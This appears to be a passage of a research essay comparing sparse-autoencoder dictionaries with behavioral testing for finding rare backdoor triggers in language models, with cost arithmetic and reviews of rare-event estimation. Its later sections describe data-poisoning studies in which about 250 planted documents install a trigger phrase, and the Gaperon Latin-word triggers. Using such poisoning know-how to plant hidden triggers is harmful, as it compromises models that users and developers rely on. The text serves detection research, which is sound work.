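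For each model and distribution, they ran about 4.3 billion random inputs to find the true probabilities, then picked up to 256 target tokens with probabilities between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$. Each estimation method could run the model about 65,000 times. By the rule of three, random sampling would need 300,000 runs to produce even the most common of these outputs reliably, and 3 billion for the rarest.

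They tried two importance sampling methods, which use gradients to estimate how replacing an input token would change the model's score for the target. One reweights the tokens at each position separately. The other takes a random walk through whole inputs, so it can pick up combinations of tokens.

The alternative, activation extrapolation, estimates the probability of a behavior without searching for an input that triggers it. Wu and Hilton's main version records the model's final activations on random inputs, splits each vector into two parts, and combines every first part with every second part as if the two were independent. From 65,000 runs, this produces over 4 billion artificial activation vectors, and the estimate is the share of them that would lead to the target token. If both parts contribute about equally to a behavior with probability $p$, the method needs only about $1/\sqrt{p}$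 runs, or roughly 32,000 when $p$ is $10^{-9}$. If only one part matters, the method has no advantage over random sampling. A simpler version fits a bell curve to the gap between the target token's score and the highest score.

Wu and Hilton scored an estimate $\hat{p}$ of the true probability $p$ by the loss $p/\hat{p} - \ln(p/\hat{p}) - 1$, which is zero for a perfect estimate and punishes underestimates more than overestimates. The averages over the eight distributions were:

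| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Bell curve | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Recombined activations | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Importance sampling, separate positions | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

The constant guess represents random sampling, in which the target would almost never appear within the budget. A method would get a loss of 1.48 for an estimate about 4 times too low or 11 times too high, and a loss of 2.62 for one about 5 times too low or 36 times too high. The best method is clearly better than guessing but still imprecise. The results also somewhat overstate the methods' accuracy, because Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's output using the true probabilities of other target tokens, which nobody would know in practice.

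The advantage of searching depends on whether the model produces some measurable signal as the search gets closer to the trigger. Wu and Hilton note that importance sampling is at least as hard as finding a failing input, and that it will probably return zero if the search fails. If a model responds only to the library's exact name, a gradient search might have very little to follow. Recombining activations would not obviously help either, because none of the recorded vectors would represent the library unless one of the random inputs contained it.

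### Using the model's internal representations

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, return to the same small models and try to search among activations more carefully. They use splitting, a technique that breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. For levels $L_1 < L_2 < \dots < L_K$ of some score $s$, where reaching the last level means that the event has occurred,

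$$P(s \geq L_K) = P(s \geq L_1)\,P(s \geq L_2 \mid s \geq L_1) \cdots P(s \geq L_K \mid s \geq L_{K-1}).$$

An event with a probability of one in a million can be split into six successive steps with a probability of one in ten each, and a few hundred samples can measure each step. Parulekar and Liu score each activation vector by how far the target token is ahead of or behind the most likely other token. After each step, they discard the vectors with the lowest scores, copy the others and move the copies at random, keeping them above the current score threshold and close to activations that ordinary inputs produce.

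The reported results are losses, not savings in samples. When the loss penalized overestimates and underestimates about equally, splitting beat all of Wu and Hilton's methods on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with recombined activations on the two-layer model. When it penalized underestimates much more, recombined activations did better than splitting because they tend to overestimate. Searches over text often returned zero for the rarest targets. The benchmark is also uncertain for these targets, since a probability of $10^{-9}$ corresponds to only about four sightings in 4.3 billion runs.

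A drawback of splitting among activations is that the vectors it finds may not correspond to any text, as Parulekar and Liu acknowledge. The method can therefore estimate the probability of a failure without producing a prompt that causes it.

Liu and colleagues use the model's activations to decide which answers to continue. They start many answers to one prompt and pause them at intervals. At each pause, they group the unfinished answers by activations, copy answers in sparse groups and drop some in crowded ones. They adjust each answer's weight so that each group still represents the same total probability. Later in the answer, they group by the score that defines the behavior, which is more informative by then.

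On one story prompt, a small model wrote a toxic continuation about once in 80,000 answers. With a budget of 14,336 answers, random sampling would find at least one in about 16% of runs, while the best version of the new method found one in about 97%. For estimating the probability, though, the method was only as good as random sampling with 2.2 times as many answers. Other versions that used activations ranged down to 1.0 times, which is no better than random sampling. A version that grouped answers only by their toxicity score was worse, equivalent to random sampling with 0.38 times as many answers.

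The two results are compatible because many of the toxic answers in a run presumably descend from the same few beginnings, so they provide little evidence of how common such beginnings are. Although the behavior had become much easier to find, its frequency was still hard to measure. Even the best version's estimates varied between runs by more than the probability they were supposed to measure.

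Angell and colleagues report a larger reduction in the number of samples needed. They alter a model's activations to make harmful answers more common, sample from the altered model and weight the results as in importance sampling. On their benchmarks, this took 10 to 20 times fewer answers than random sampling, and about 500 answers were enough to estimate probabilities near one in 10,000. But when Liu and colleagues ran the method on their story prompt, the spread of its estimates implied that each sample was worth only about 0.6 random samples. The difference could come from the model, the behavior or the settings, but it suggests a reduction measured on one task may not carry over to another.

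Both of these methods keep the prompt fixed, so they reduce the sampling needed to see a behavior with a low expression rate, but they don't help with a low trigger rate. If the prompt does not mention the library, no method of sampling answers to it will show what the model does when the library appears.

In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) apply splitting to the prompts instead, using only the model's answers. They turn random points in a low-dimensional space into short strings of tokens, find the points that lead to the worst answers and explore nearby. They induced severe failures in 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and estimated the probability of these failures with as few as 200 evaluations.

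The failures were excessively long answers and, on the ten open models, repetitive ones. These come in degrees, so the search can use a somewhat longer answer as a sign of progress. A flaw that appears only when a prompt names the library would probably have no such intermediate steps. The probabilities also refer to the artificial prompts that the method generates, and Eshra and colleagues warn against reading them as estimates of how often the failures happen in real use.

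### Finding a failure, measuring it and ruling it out

A deliberate search can prove that a model is able to fail, but Jones and colleagues point out that the failures it finds may be too rare to occur in practice. To estimate the probability of failure, testers also need to specify which prompts they care about and how likely each one is.

We can sometimes estimate the probability of a failure without being able to find an input that causes it. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a function that scrambles its input into what looks like a random number. Finding an input that gives one particular output is computationally infeasible, but the probability of that output is easy to estimate by treating the outputs as random.

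Showing that a failure never happens is harder than seeing it once. A random test of $n$ prompts that finds nothing gives an upper bound of $3/n$, which shrinks as the test grows but never reaches zero. The bound applies only to the product of the three rates, $t \times e \times r$. After 1.5 million prompts without a sighting, that product is probably below 2 in a million, but the trigger could still be common if the model rarely responds to it or the grader usually misses the result. A deliberate search that finds nothing gives no such bound, because it may have covered the wrong prompts. Parulekar and Liu describe their estimates as diagnostic evidence, not a guarantee of safety.

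### What one sighting leaves open

Suppose the grader has flagged one flawed program in 1.5 million. This gives only a rough estimate of $p$, the rate at which such programs occur. With one sighting in $n$ trials, the 95% confidence interval for $p$ runs from about $0.025/n$ to $5.6/n$, so the upper end is about 220 times the lower end.

A single sighting also doesn't show that there was a trigger. Models sometimes write insecure code by accident, and if this happens in one answer in 1,000, the test will turn up about 1,500 accidental cases for every few that the library causes. The library's effect would be hard to notice even with a perfect grader. The claim that a single sighting is enough works best for behavior that the model almost never shows without the trigger.

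A sensible next step is to run the same prompt again, say 20 times. If 8 of the new answers contain the flaw, the elicitation probability is around 0.4 and something in the prompt is almost certainly responsible. If none do, it is probably below 0.15, and the original answer may have been an accident.

The testers still have to find which part of the prompt triggers the flaw. If the trigger is a single phrase, they can keep half of the prompt, check whether the flaw still appears, and continue with the half that contains the trigger. A prompt of 500 tokens takes about nine rounds. If the flaw appears in each answer with probability 0.4 when the trigger is present, it will be absent from all ten answers in a round only 0.6% of the time. At ten answers per round, the search takes about 90 answers, far fewer than the 1.5 million prompts it took to see the flaw.

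The search becomes much harder if the elicitation probability is low. At one in 10,000, testers need 30,000 answers per round by the rule of three. Cutting a prompt in half may also remove the request for code, or separate two details that trigger the behavior only in combination. Testers would have to replace small parts of the prompt one at a time and keep the rest intact.

Even then, a change in the result does not prove that testers have removed the trigger. Angell and colleagues found that harmless rewording can shift the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. Testers would need to compare the change with the effect of editing unrelated parts of the prompt.

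The words that trigger the flaw don't fully identify the concept the model is responding to. It might be responding to the library's name, the company that makes it, or the kind of program people write with it. Testers can separate these explanations by describing the library without naming it, or by asking for similar programs that use better-known libraries. As long as the flaw appears often when the trigger is present, each comparison takes only a few dozen answers.

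## The two costs on the same stream of text

A dictionary needs many mentions of the obscure library, while a behavioral test needs only one that leads to a flaw the grader notices. This gives the test a large advantage when both methods use the same text. Any text long enough for the dictionary to learn the trigger contains it many times, so a tester who gave the model that text would have had just as many chances to see the behavior.

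Let $k$ be the number of occurrences the dictionary needs, and let $q$ be the expression rate times the recognition rate, which is the probability that the test catches the behavior on any one occurrence. If the occurrences are independent, the chance that the tester misses the behavior every time is

$$(1-q)^k.$$

In the running example, the model writes the flaw half the time and the grader notices it four times in five, so $q$ is 0.4. If the dictionary needs 300 occurrences of the trigger, the chance that the behavioral test misses all of them is less than $10^{-66}$. Even when $q$ is 0.01, that chance is about 5%.

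The trigger rate does not appear in this formula, so rarity alone doesn't determine which method needs less text. If the trigger were ten times rarer, both methods would need ten times as much text, and the test would still need less by the same factor. The comparison depends on how often the test catches the behavior and how many occurrences the dictionary needs.

### The break-even point

Nobody appears to have measured the two costs side by side, so the comparison has to rely on arithmetic from stated assumptions. Suppose the trigger appears with frequency $f$ per token. The dictionary needs $k/f$ tokens and, if the relationship measured on Claude 3 Sonnet holds, about $1/f$ alive latents. By the rule of three, the test needs $3/(fq)$ tokens for a 95% chance of catching the behavior. The test therefore needs less text when

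$$\frac{3}{fq} < \frac{k}{f}, \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad q > \frac{3}{k}.$$

With $k = 300$, the break-even value of $q$ is 1%. For the library, at one mention in 100 million tokens, the dictionary needs 30 billion tokens, and the test compares as follows:

| $q$ | Tokens the test needs | Dictionary's text relative to the test's | Chance that the test catches the behavior in 30 billion tokens |
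|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 million | 100 times as much | nearly 100% |
| 0.4 | 750 million | 40 times as much | nearly 100% |
| 0.01 | 30 billion | the same | 95% |
| 0.001 | 300 billion | a tenth as much | 26% |

The dictionary does better in the last row because it doesn't need the model to misbehave. All 300 mentions help train the latent, including those where the code is sound.

The value of 300 is a round number within a wide range. Under plausible training budgets for the largest Claude dictionary, the count at the frequency floor could be anywhere from 35 to 3,400, which would move the break-even value of $q$ from about 9% down to 0.1%. The comparison also uses a stricter standard for the test than for the dictionary, because a concept at the frequency floor has an even chance of getting a latent, while the factor of 3 gives the test a 95% chance of a sighting. For an even chance,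 the test needs only $0.69/(fq)$ tokens, and with $k = 300$ it would need less text than the dictionary whenever $q$ is above 0.23%.

Repeated mentions within a document favor the dictionary. If each document that mentions the library does so five times, 300 mentions give the tester only 60 independent prompts, and the break-even value rises to 5%. But the dictionary may also learn less from five mentions in one document than from five in different documents.

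The formula assumes that the dictionary has enough latents to make use of its text, but many published dictionaries have too few. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries of about 16,000 and 65,000 latents on Alibaba's Qwen3 1.7B, setting aside about 9 billion tokens, and said that such training takes a lot of compute. If the relationship from Claude holds here, a concept at the floor of the larger dictionary would occur about 140,000 times in that much text. A behavioral test on the same text would have an advantage if it caught the behavior in as few as one in 46,000 of those occurrences. The library would come up about 90 times and almost certainly get no latent.

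### Reusing the same text

The dictionary could narrow the gap by training on the same text more than once. In *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026) trained dictionaries of 16,000 to 128,000 latents on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. They fixed the total number of training tokens and varied how many were different. With the largest budget, 1.28 billion tokens, the smallest dictionary came close to its best reconstruction with 20 to 40 million different tokens, and the largest with 160 to 320 million. The amount of text needed grew roughly in proportion to the number of latents, as expected if each feature needs a fixed number of occurrences. Beyond those amounts, repeating the same activations worked nearly as well as using new ones, and in most settings 8 to 64 passes were enough to replace fresh text.

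If eight passes over 38 mentions of the library trained a dictionary as well as 300 separate mentions, the break-even value of $q$ would rise from 1% to about 8%. In the running example, the test would still need less text, but only by a factor of five.

One reason to doubt that rare features benefit this much is the tolerance Koriagin and colleagues used. They counted a dictionary as close to its best if its explained variance, the share of the variation in the activations that it reconstructs, was within 0.005 of the highest value. Their dictionaries used 32 latents per token on average. If these contribute equally, a feature that appears once in 128,000 tokens accounts for less than a millionth of the explained variance, so a dictionary could lose more than 20,000 such features and stay within the tolerance.

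The other reason is that larger dictionaries seem to benefit less from repetition. In the equation that best fits their results, doubling the number of latents reduces the useful number of repeats by about 31%. At the 100 million latents needed for the library, the useful number of repeats would be about 3% of what it is at 128,000 latents. This extrapolates by a factor of nearly 800 from single training runs, so the exact figure means little, but the trend is bad for rare triggers.

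### The cost in compute

The difference in compute is larger than the difference in text. Templeton and colleagues note that the cost of training an autoencoder is proportional to the number of latents times the number of training steps. Both have to grow as the trigger gets rarer:

$$\text{training compute} \propto \frac{1}{f} \times \frac{k}{f} = \frac{k}{f^2}.$$

A feature dictionary therefore needs 100 times as much compute to learn a trigger that is ten times rarer, while a behavioral test needs only ten times as much.

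A model the size of Llama 3.1 8B has 8 billion parameters and 4,096 numbers in each activation vector. Running it takes about 2 operations per parameter, or 16 billion per token. In the autoencoder, the encoder and decoder each need about $2 \times 4{,}096$ operations per latent, and computing the corrections takes about twice their combined total, so training needs roughly 49,000 operations per latent per token. With 100 million latents and none of them dead, that is 4.9 trillion operations per token, about 300 times as many as running the model. The dictionary would have about 820 billion parameters, 100 times as many as the model.

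For the test, assume prompts of 500 tokens, answers of 500 tokens, and a grader of the same size as the model that reads both. With $q = 0.4$ and $k = 300$, the totals are:

| Trigger rate | Alive latents | Dictionary, operations | Test, operations | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million tokens | 1 million | $2.0 \times 10^{19}$ | $4.8 \times 10^{17}$ | 40 |
| 1 in 10 million | 10 million | $1.5 \times 10^{21}$ | $4.8 \times 10^{18}$ | 320 |
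| 1 in 100 million (the library) | 100 million | $1.5 \times 10^{23}$ | $4.8 \times 10^{19}$ | 3,100 |
| 1 in 1 billion | 1 billion | $1.5 \times 10^{25}$ | $4.8 \times 10^{20}$ | 31,000 |

The compute for the library's dictionary would be enough to train the 8-billion-parameter model itself on about 3 trillion tokens, at the usual estimate of 6 operations per parameter per token. This fits with Templeton and colleagues' expectation that finding all of a model's features, in every layer, would take much more compute than training the model did.

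The break-even point also moves when we compare compute instead of text. When the test catches the behavior once in 1,000 occurrences, the dictionary needs a tenth as much text as the test but nearly eight times as much compute. For the library, the dictionary uses less compute than the test only when $q$ falls below about 1 in 7,700.

These ratios depend heavily on the assumptions. An autoencoder that keeps only a few latents per token could in principle skip most of the work in the decoder and in the corrections, reducing the library's ratio from 3,100 to about 500. The ratio also falls for larger models, because the test's compute grows with the number of parameters, while most of the dictionary's compute grows only with the length of the activation vectors. With a trillion parameters and activation vectors of 16,384 numbers, the test would need 125 times as much compute and the dictionary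 a little over four times as much, so the ratio would be about 110. However, Gao and colleagues found that larger models need larger dictionaries to reach the same reconstruction error.

The quadratic estimate may also be too steep. If the amount of text grows only as the number of latents to the power 0.65, as Gao and colleagues found on GPT-4, a trigger ten times rarer would need about 45 times as much compute, not 100. That trend may understate what rare features need, but even 45 times is well above the tenfold increase for the behavioral test.

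Repeating text saves little compute, because it only avoids running the model to produce new activations, which is a tiny part of the total when the dictionary is so much larger than the model. By Koriagin and colleagues' cost formula, eight passes over the same text would save about 0.3% of the compute for the library's dictionary. The saving in storage is more useful. At 8 kibibytes per token, activations for 30 billion tokens take up about 224 tebibytes, and those for an eighth of the text would take up about 28 tebibytes.

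Templeton and colleagues suggest two ways to train dictionaries with fewer resources. A mixture of experts, in which only part of the network works on each token, would reduce the compute needed for many latents. Using information about how activations affect the model's output might allow the autoencoder to learn rare features from fewer examples, which would reduce $k$. Only the second would change how much text a dictionary needs compared with a behavioral test.

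### Reading a mention and acting on it

The same-text argument wrongly counts every mention of the library as a chance for the model to misbehave. When text is used to train a dictionary, the model only reads it while the autoencoder records the activations. The model isn't asked to write a program, so it has no chance to misbehave. For example, a web page announcing a new version of the library helps the dictionary learn the concept but gives a tester no evidence about the model's behavior.

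The tester can turn the page into a prompt, for example by asking the model to write a program based on it. The tester has to do this for every page, because they don't know which one matters, but the compute estimates already include an answer for every prompt. Choosing a request that brings out the behavior is harder. A tester who asked for summaries could go through all 30 billion tokens without seeing any flawed code.

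If the tester uses ordinary text without adding requests, the expression rate $q$ has to be an average over all mentions. If one mention in 20 comes with a request for code, $q$ falls from 0.4 to 0.02, and the test needs 15 billion tokens, half as many as the dictionary. If the share were one in 100, the dictionary would need less text than the test.

A dictionary can also learn a concept in one setting and detect it in another. Templeton and colleagues trained their dictionaries on text alone, yet many of the latents responded to images of the same things, and the latent for security vulnerabilities responded both to flawed code and to discussions of it. The training text included no conversations in the format Claude uses with its users. The latents still worked on such conversations, but a trigger that exists only in that format, such as a particular pattern of turns, would have been missing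 from the training text.

So the dictionary's $k$ occurrences can come from anywhere the concept appears, while the test can use only those where the model has a chance to act. For a trigger that people often discuss but rarely use, this difference could reverse the result.

### Behavior that leaves no visible trace

The recognition rate may be very low. If the flaw in the code is so subtle that the grader notices it only once in 1,000 times, $q$ is 0.0005 and the test needs 600 billion tokens, 20 times as many as the dictionary. If the answer shows no sign of the flaw, the test cannot succeed with any amount of text.

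Testers can often raise the recognition rate by checking each answer more thoroughly. For code, they could run the program, attack it, or scan it for known kinds of flaws. If this raised the rate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10, the test would need only 6 billion tokens. Better grading would probably cost less than using a hundred times as many prompts, but any grader is limited in how well it can judge a false statement that nobody can check, or a plan that the model has not yet acted on.

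The dictionary has an advantage here because the latent for the library is active whether or not the flaw is noticeable. In their study of deception, Templeton and colleagues found that a latent for internal conflict was relevant, which they might not have predicted. But an active latent does not prove bad behavior, and if the output shows nothing wrong, researchers have no outcome to check their interpretation against. They might find a latent for the library and have no reason to think it more suspicious than the latents for other libraries.

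The dictionary can reveal the concept without the grader's help, but someone still has to recognize the harm to establish that the concept is a trigger. This limits how much a low recognition rate helps the dictionary.

### Knowing what to look for

A tester has to tell the grader which behavior counts as a failure. If nobody has thought of security flaws, the grader may approve every program that uses the library. Training a dictionary doesn't require anyone to define failure, which is why Peng and colleagues recommend dictionaries for unknown concepts.

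Peng and colleagues' examples in support of this mostly start from something the researcher has already chosen. In one, researchers know which news headlines attracted clicks and look for concepts that predict this, without knowing the concepts beforehand. The equivalent for triggers would be to look for latents that predict flawed code, which requires programs already labeled as flawed or sound, and so the results of a behavioral test. The researchers would also need more than one sighting, because they couldn't tell from a single flawed program which of its thousands of active latents matter.

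In another of their examples, researchers start from a task, such as completing a poem, and ask which concepts the model represents while doing it. This requires a prompt, though not a known failure. To see the library's latent activate, researchers would have to choose a prompt that mentions the library.

Without an outcome or a prompt to start from, the investigator has to decide which of 100 million latents deserve attention. This requires a view about which kinds of concept are worrying, much as the tester needs a view about which kinds of behavior are. The investigator would immediately notice a latent labeled "deceiving the user", but not one labeled with the name of a software library.

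The grader's instructions can also be fairly general. A tester might ask whether an answer contains anything a careful programmer would object to. This covers many flaws nobody listed, but it also produces more false alarms.

### Using the latent again

After training, the dictionary can detect mentions of the library with almost no extra computation. Checking one latent takes about 8,000 operations per token, compared with 16 billion to run the 8-billion-parameter model. It could flag every request that mentions the library, even when the model's answer is sound, which a test result doesn't do by itself.

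But once testers have traced the flaw to the library, they can build a detector too. Searching for the library's name would probably be enough. For a less definite concept, they could train a simple classifier on the model's activations. Peng and colleagues describe two large comparisons between autoencoders and other methods. In the first, on 113 classification tasks, classifiers that used an autoencoder's latents did no better than ones that used the original activations. In the second, on 500 concepts, four simpler methods, including asking a language model whether the concept was present, did better than the autoencoder.

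These comparisons used many labeled examples, and testers may have very few. With only a handful, Templeton and colleagues got better results from latents than from directions they built by subtracting the activations on negative examples from those on positive ones. They built the directions from the same examples that had led them to the latents. They couldn't interpret any of the directions from the text that activated them, and most didn't change the model's behavior as expected, even when the latent did. They tried this in only a few case studies and don't claim that the alternatives fail in general.

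Reusing the latent therefore saves some work when examples are scarce and a text search won't work. It doesn't make the trigger easier to find, and a classifier needs far less text than a dictionary with 100 million latents.

### One bill for many triggers

Templeton and colleagues describe dictionary learning as a one-time computation that yields millions of latents, so it may seem unfair to attribute all of that compute to one trigger. Divided among 100 million latents, the $1.5 \times 10^{23}$ operations in the running example come to $1.5 \times 10^{15}$ each, about what it takes to run the 8-billion-parameter model on 92,000 tokens.

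Like the dictionary, the test can cover many triggers with the same text. The 1.5 million prompts that give a 95% chance of revealing the library's effect give at least that chance for each other trigger that is as common and as easy to catch, however many there are. Dividing the amount of text each method needs by the number of triggers therefore leaves the ratio between them unchanged. Testers can also keep the answers and grade them again when they think of another kind of failure.

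Many of the dictionary's latents have nothing to do with bad behavior. These are valuable to someone who wants to understand the model, but less so to someone who only wants to find triggers and has to rule most of them out. Suppose researchers manually increase each latent's activation on ten requests and grade the answers, with the same lengths as before. For 100 million latents, this takes about $3.2 \times 10^{22}$ operations, nearly 700 times as many as the entire behavioral test.

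As Templeton and colleagues say, researchers who know the application can find its latents quickly and with little effort, typically using one or a few well-chosen prompts. An investigator looking for an unknown trigger doesn't know which prompts to choose.

### Triggers built from common latents

The most serious objection is that the dictionary may not need a separate latent for the trigger, because a combination of common latents could represent it. For the obscure library, these might be one latent for a programming language and another for some specialized kind of data.

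Combinations can be very rare even when their parts are common. If two independent latents are each active on one token in 10,000, they are active together on one token in 100 million, which is the library's frequency. Each latent is about 100 times as common as a concept at the floor of the smallest Claude dictionary. So a dictionary with a million latents might express the library with a small fraction of the resources needed for one with 100 million.

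This would undermine the claim that a dictionary cannot represent anything below its floor, but someone would still have to find which combination of latents represents the trigger. The largest Claude dictionary has about 12 million alive latents, which form 72 trillion pairs. Trying each pair on one request to the 8-billion-parameter model would take about 48 million times as much compute as the behavioral test. The trigger might also be a combination of three latents, which would require trying far more combinations.

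Restricting the search to pairs that occur in real text could still leave researchers with many pairs to check. With 300 latents active, each token has about 45,000 pairs, so the 100 million tokens that contain one mention of the library have up to 4.5 trillion occurrences of pairs. The right pair also appears only when the text mentions the library, and by then a tester using the same text has had a chance to see the flaw.

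The latents also have to combine predictably when several features are present. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) tests this by training autoencoders on artificial activations built from 10, 50 or 100 known features in 50 dimensions. Each feature is active on a fifth of the samples, so any given pair occurs on 4% of them. This is a sensible way to study combinations in general, but a pair that occurs once in 100 million tokens is far rarer. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) argues that sparse autoencoders fail at compositional generalization, meaning they don't properly handle new combinations of familiar concepts. If so, we should trust the latents least on rare combinations.

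The reconstruction may well also omit details that distinguish one obscure library from another. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations with the output of their largest dictionary, the model predicted text only about as well as one trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

Combinations are much more useful for explaining a failure that someone has already seen. Templeton and colleagues asked Claude for the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. They estimated how much each active latent contributed to the answer "Sacramento", and the top five were latents for Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers. Ranking the latents by activity worked less well, placing the Lakers latent 70th and the California latent 97th. The researchers admit that the example is somewhat cherry-picked. Still, a tester with one flawed program could use the same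 method to find which combination of concepts led to it, without examining trillions of pairs.

The behavioral test doesn't depend on how the model represents the trigger. If two ordinary conditions together cause the flaw, the test needs a prompt that contains both, and the amount of text it needs depends only on how often such prompts occur.

### Triggers that are not in the text

If the trigger never occurs, the same-text argument gives the test no advantage. Koriagin and colleagues point out that a feature with probability $p$ per token is absent from $U$ independent tokens with probability $(1-p)^U$, and that repeating those tokens does not change this. For the library, the probability of absence is about 37% with 100 million tokens and 5% with 300 million. A secret phrase that nobody writes by accident has a probability close to zero, so no realistic amount of ordinary text would contain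 it.

A trigger that is absent from today's text can still matter. Wu and Hilton observe that very rare inputs can become much more likely when the inputs change after training, especially when an attacker chooses them. Someone who knows the secret phrase can use it in every request. Developers could not then use the trigger rate they measured on ordinary text to estimate how often the model misbehaves in use.

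When a trigger is rare, reading more of the same text is a poor strategy for both methods. Testers can instead write their own prompts or run a guided search for inputs that cause the behavior, and researchers can add text on particular subjects to the dictionary's training data. These approaches make the trigger more frequent only if the new text happens to include it.

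## Planted triggers and enriched training data

Researchers can check these calculations on models with a deliberately planted trigger, because they know what the trigger is and roughly how often it occurs. Nobody appears to have tested both methods on the same hidden trigger and measured how much text each needed to find it. But several experiments show what a dictionary finds at a known trigger frequency, and that frequency determines how much text a random test should need.

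### A trigger learned from 250 documents

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) from Anthropic, UK AISI and the Alan Turing Institute studied how few planted documents it takes to give a model a trigger. They trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. To plant a harmless behavior, writing nonsense after a particular phrase, they mixed 100, 250 or 500 documents into the training text. That text was usually 20 tokens per parameter, or 12 billion tokens for the smallest models and 260 billion for the largest.

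They measured success by perplexity, which is higher when text is harder to predict, and did not report a percentage of successful attempts. With 250 documents, the phrase raised the perplexity of the output by more than 200 in models of every size. An increase of 50 already made the text noticeably worse. With 100 documents, the trigger did not work in any of the models. Success depended on the number of documents rather than their share of the training text. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the tokens for the smallest models and 0.00016% for the largest.

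It is unclear whether this would hold for the obscure library. Anthropic notes that earlier work found flawed code harder to plant than nonsense, and that this pattern may not extend to larger models.

Below, we compare what the two methods require if each document contains the phrase once. We assume that the dictionary needs 300 occurrences and has the floor measured on Claude 3 Sonnet. For the test, we assume that the model produces nonsense every time the phrase appears and that the grader notices it.

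| | 600 million parameters | 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger rate | 1 in 48 million tokens | 1 in 1.04 billion tokens |
| Alive latents for an even chance | 48 million | 1 billion |
| Text for the dictionary | 14 billion tokens | 312 billion tokens |
| Text for a 95% chance in the test | 144 million tokens | 3.1 billion tokens |
| Prompts of 500 tokens | 290,000 | 6.2 million |

For both models, the dictionary would need slightly more text than the model's entire training set, which contains the phrase only 250 times. To cover the trigger in the largest model, the dictionary would also need about 90 times as many alive latents as the largest Claude dictionary.

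The floor might matter less if the relevant feature stays active after the phrase. The 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, or one in every 620,000 tokens used to train the largest model. A feature active on all of them would be about 19 times as common as a concept at the floor of the largest Claude dictionary. But a feature that responds to nonsense would reveal only the behavior, not the phrase that causes it.

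The planted documents contain nonsense, so if a prompt in a behavioral test includes some of it, the grader can't tell whether the model is misbehaving or just continuing the text. To avoid this, the prompt would have to stop right after the trigger phrase. But someone who read one of these documents would probably notice something was wrong without running the model.

Both estimates also assume that researchers can sample the text containing the planted documents, since clean text from elsewhere may never include the trigger phrase.

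### A trigger in one example out of 5,000

In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) ran the experiment that comes closest to testing the floor directly. They trained dictionaries on Gaperon, a family of English and French models whose developers had planted two harmless triggers, each made of three Latin words. One trigger makes the model continue an English text in French, and the other makes it continue in German.

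Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025), in *Gaperon*, planted 25,600 examples of each trigger and tested the models on 1,000 new documents. The model with 8 billion parameters switched to French 98.9% of the time and to German 98.3%, so the triggers' expression rate is close to 1.

Antoun and colleagues trained their dictionaries on 4 billion tokens and varied how often the triggers appeared. Triggers appeared in about 0.02% of the examples in the ordinary mixture, 1% in an enriched mixture, and none in a third mixture. To find relevant latents, they compared activations on the trigger's last token with those on translation requests and about 100 million tokens of ordinary text. They gave each latent an F1 score, where 1 is perfect.

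The table gives the scores for the 8-billion-parameter model. Each group contains dictionaries of about 33,000 and 131,000 latents, trained at two sparsity settings on three parts of a layer. The first number is the best score of any latent in the group, and the second is the median of the dictionaries' best scores.

| Layer and trigger | Trigger in 0.02% of examples | Trigger in 1% of examples |
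|---|---|---|
| Layer 15, French | 0.946 / 0.324 | 1.000 / 1.000 |
| Layer 15, German | 0.946 / 0.700 | 1.000 / 1.000 |
| Layer 26, French | 0.296 / 0.130 | 0.868 / 0.129 |
| Layer 26, German | 0.266 / 0.097 | 0.743 / 0.106 |

At layer 15, making the trigger 50 times as frequent took a typical dictionary from a mediocre latent to a perfect one. At layer 26, it improved the best dictionary but not the typical one, so rarity was not the only obstacle there.

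The scores for the ordinary mixture are surprisingly high. If each example fills the researchers' 1,024-token context, a trigger appears about once in 5 million tokens, or 780 times in the whole training text. (Each trigger would appear about half as often if the 0.02% covers both.) By the relationship measured on Claude, a dictionary with 131,000 latents has a floor near one in 131,000 tokens. The trigger is about 39 times rarer than that, yet the best dictionary had a latent that detected it well.

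The feature's strength may be part of the explanation. A feature 39 times rarer than the floor could still get a latent if it shifted the activations about six times as far as a typical feature, which is plausible for something that switches the model to another language. But in the dictionaries trained without any triggers, the best latents at layer 15 still scored 0.82 for French and 0.91 for German, which suggests another explanation. These latents must have learned something else that is also active on the trigger and on little other text.

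This is evidence against the simple coverage argument that a dictionary can reveal a trigger only if the trigger appeared many times in its training data. It is weaker evidence that a dictionary would reveal an unknown trigger, because Antoun and colleagues found these latents by ranking all latents on prompts that contained the trigger. Without such prompts, an investigator would have to guess from a latent's usual activations that it also responds to three particular Latin words.

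A random test on the same text would need about 15,000 examples, or 15 million tokens, for a 95% chance of including a trigger. That is about 0.4% of the text Antoun and colleagues used for each dictionary, though they did not try to find the minimum needed. Using the enriched text would reduce the number of test examples by the same factor of 50, to about 300, provided that the prompts end where the model can respond to the trigger.

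### Detecting a trigger without controlling it

Even a latent that detects the trigger perfectly may have little effect on the behavior. Antoun and colleagues increased the activations of latents on ordinary English prompts and checked whether the model switched language. They also set the most promising latents to zero on prompts with the trigger.

In the enriched dictionaries at layer 15, the latents that could control the switch to French were in the residual stream, the running total to which each part of the model adds its output. Increasing one of them made the model continue 89% of ordinary prompts in French. Setting that dictionary's selected latents to zero reduced French responses to triggered prompts from 82% to 3%. Dictionaries for the attention and feed-forward parts of the same layer also had latents with an F1 score of 1, but increasing these produced French at most 2% of the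 time.

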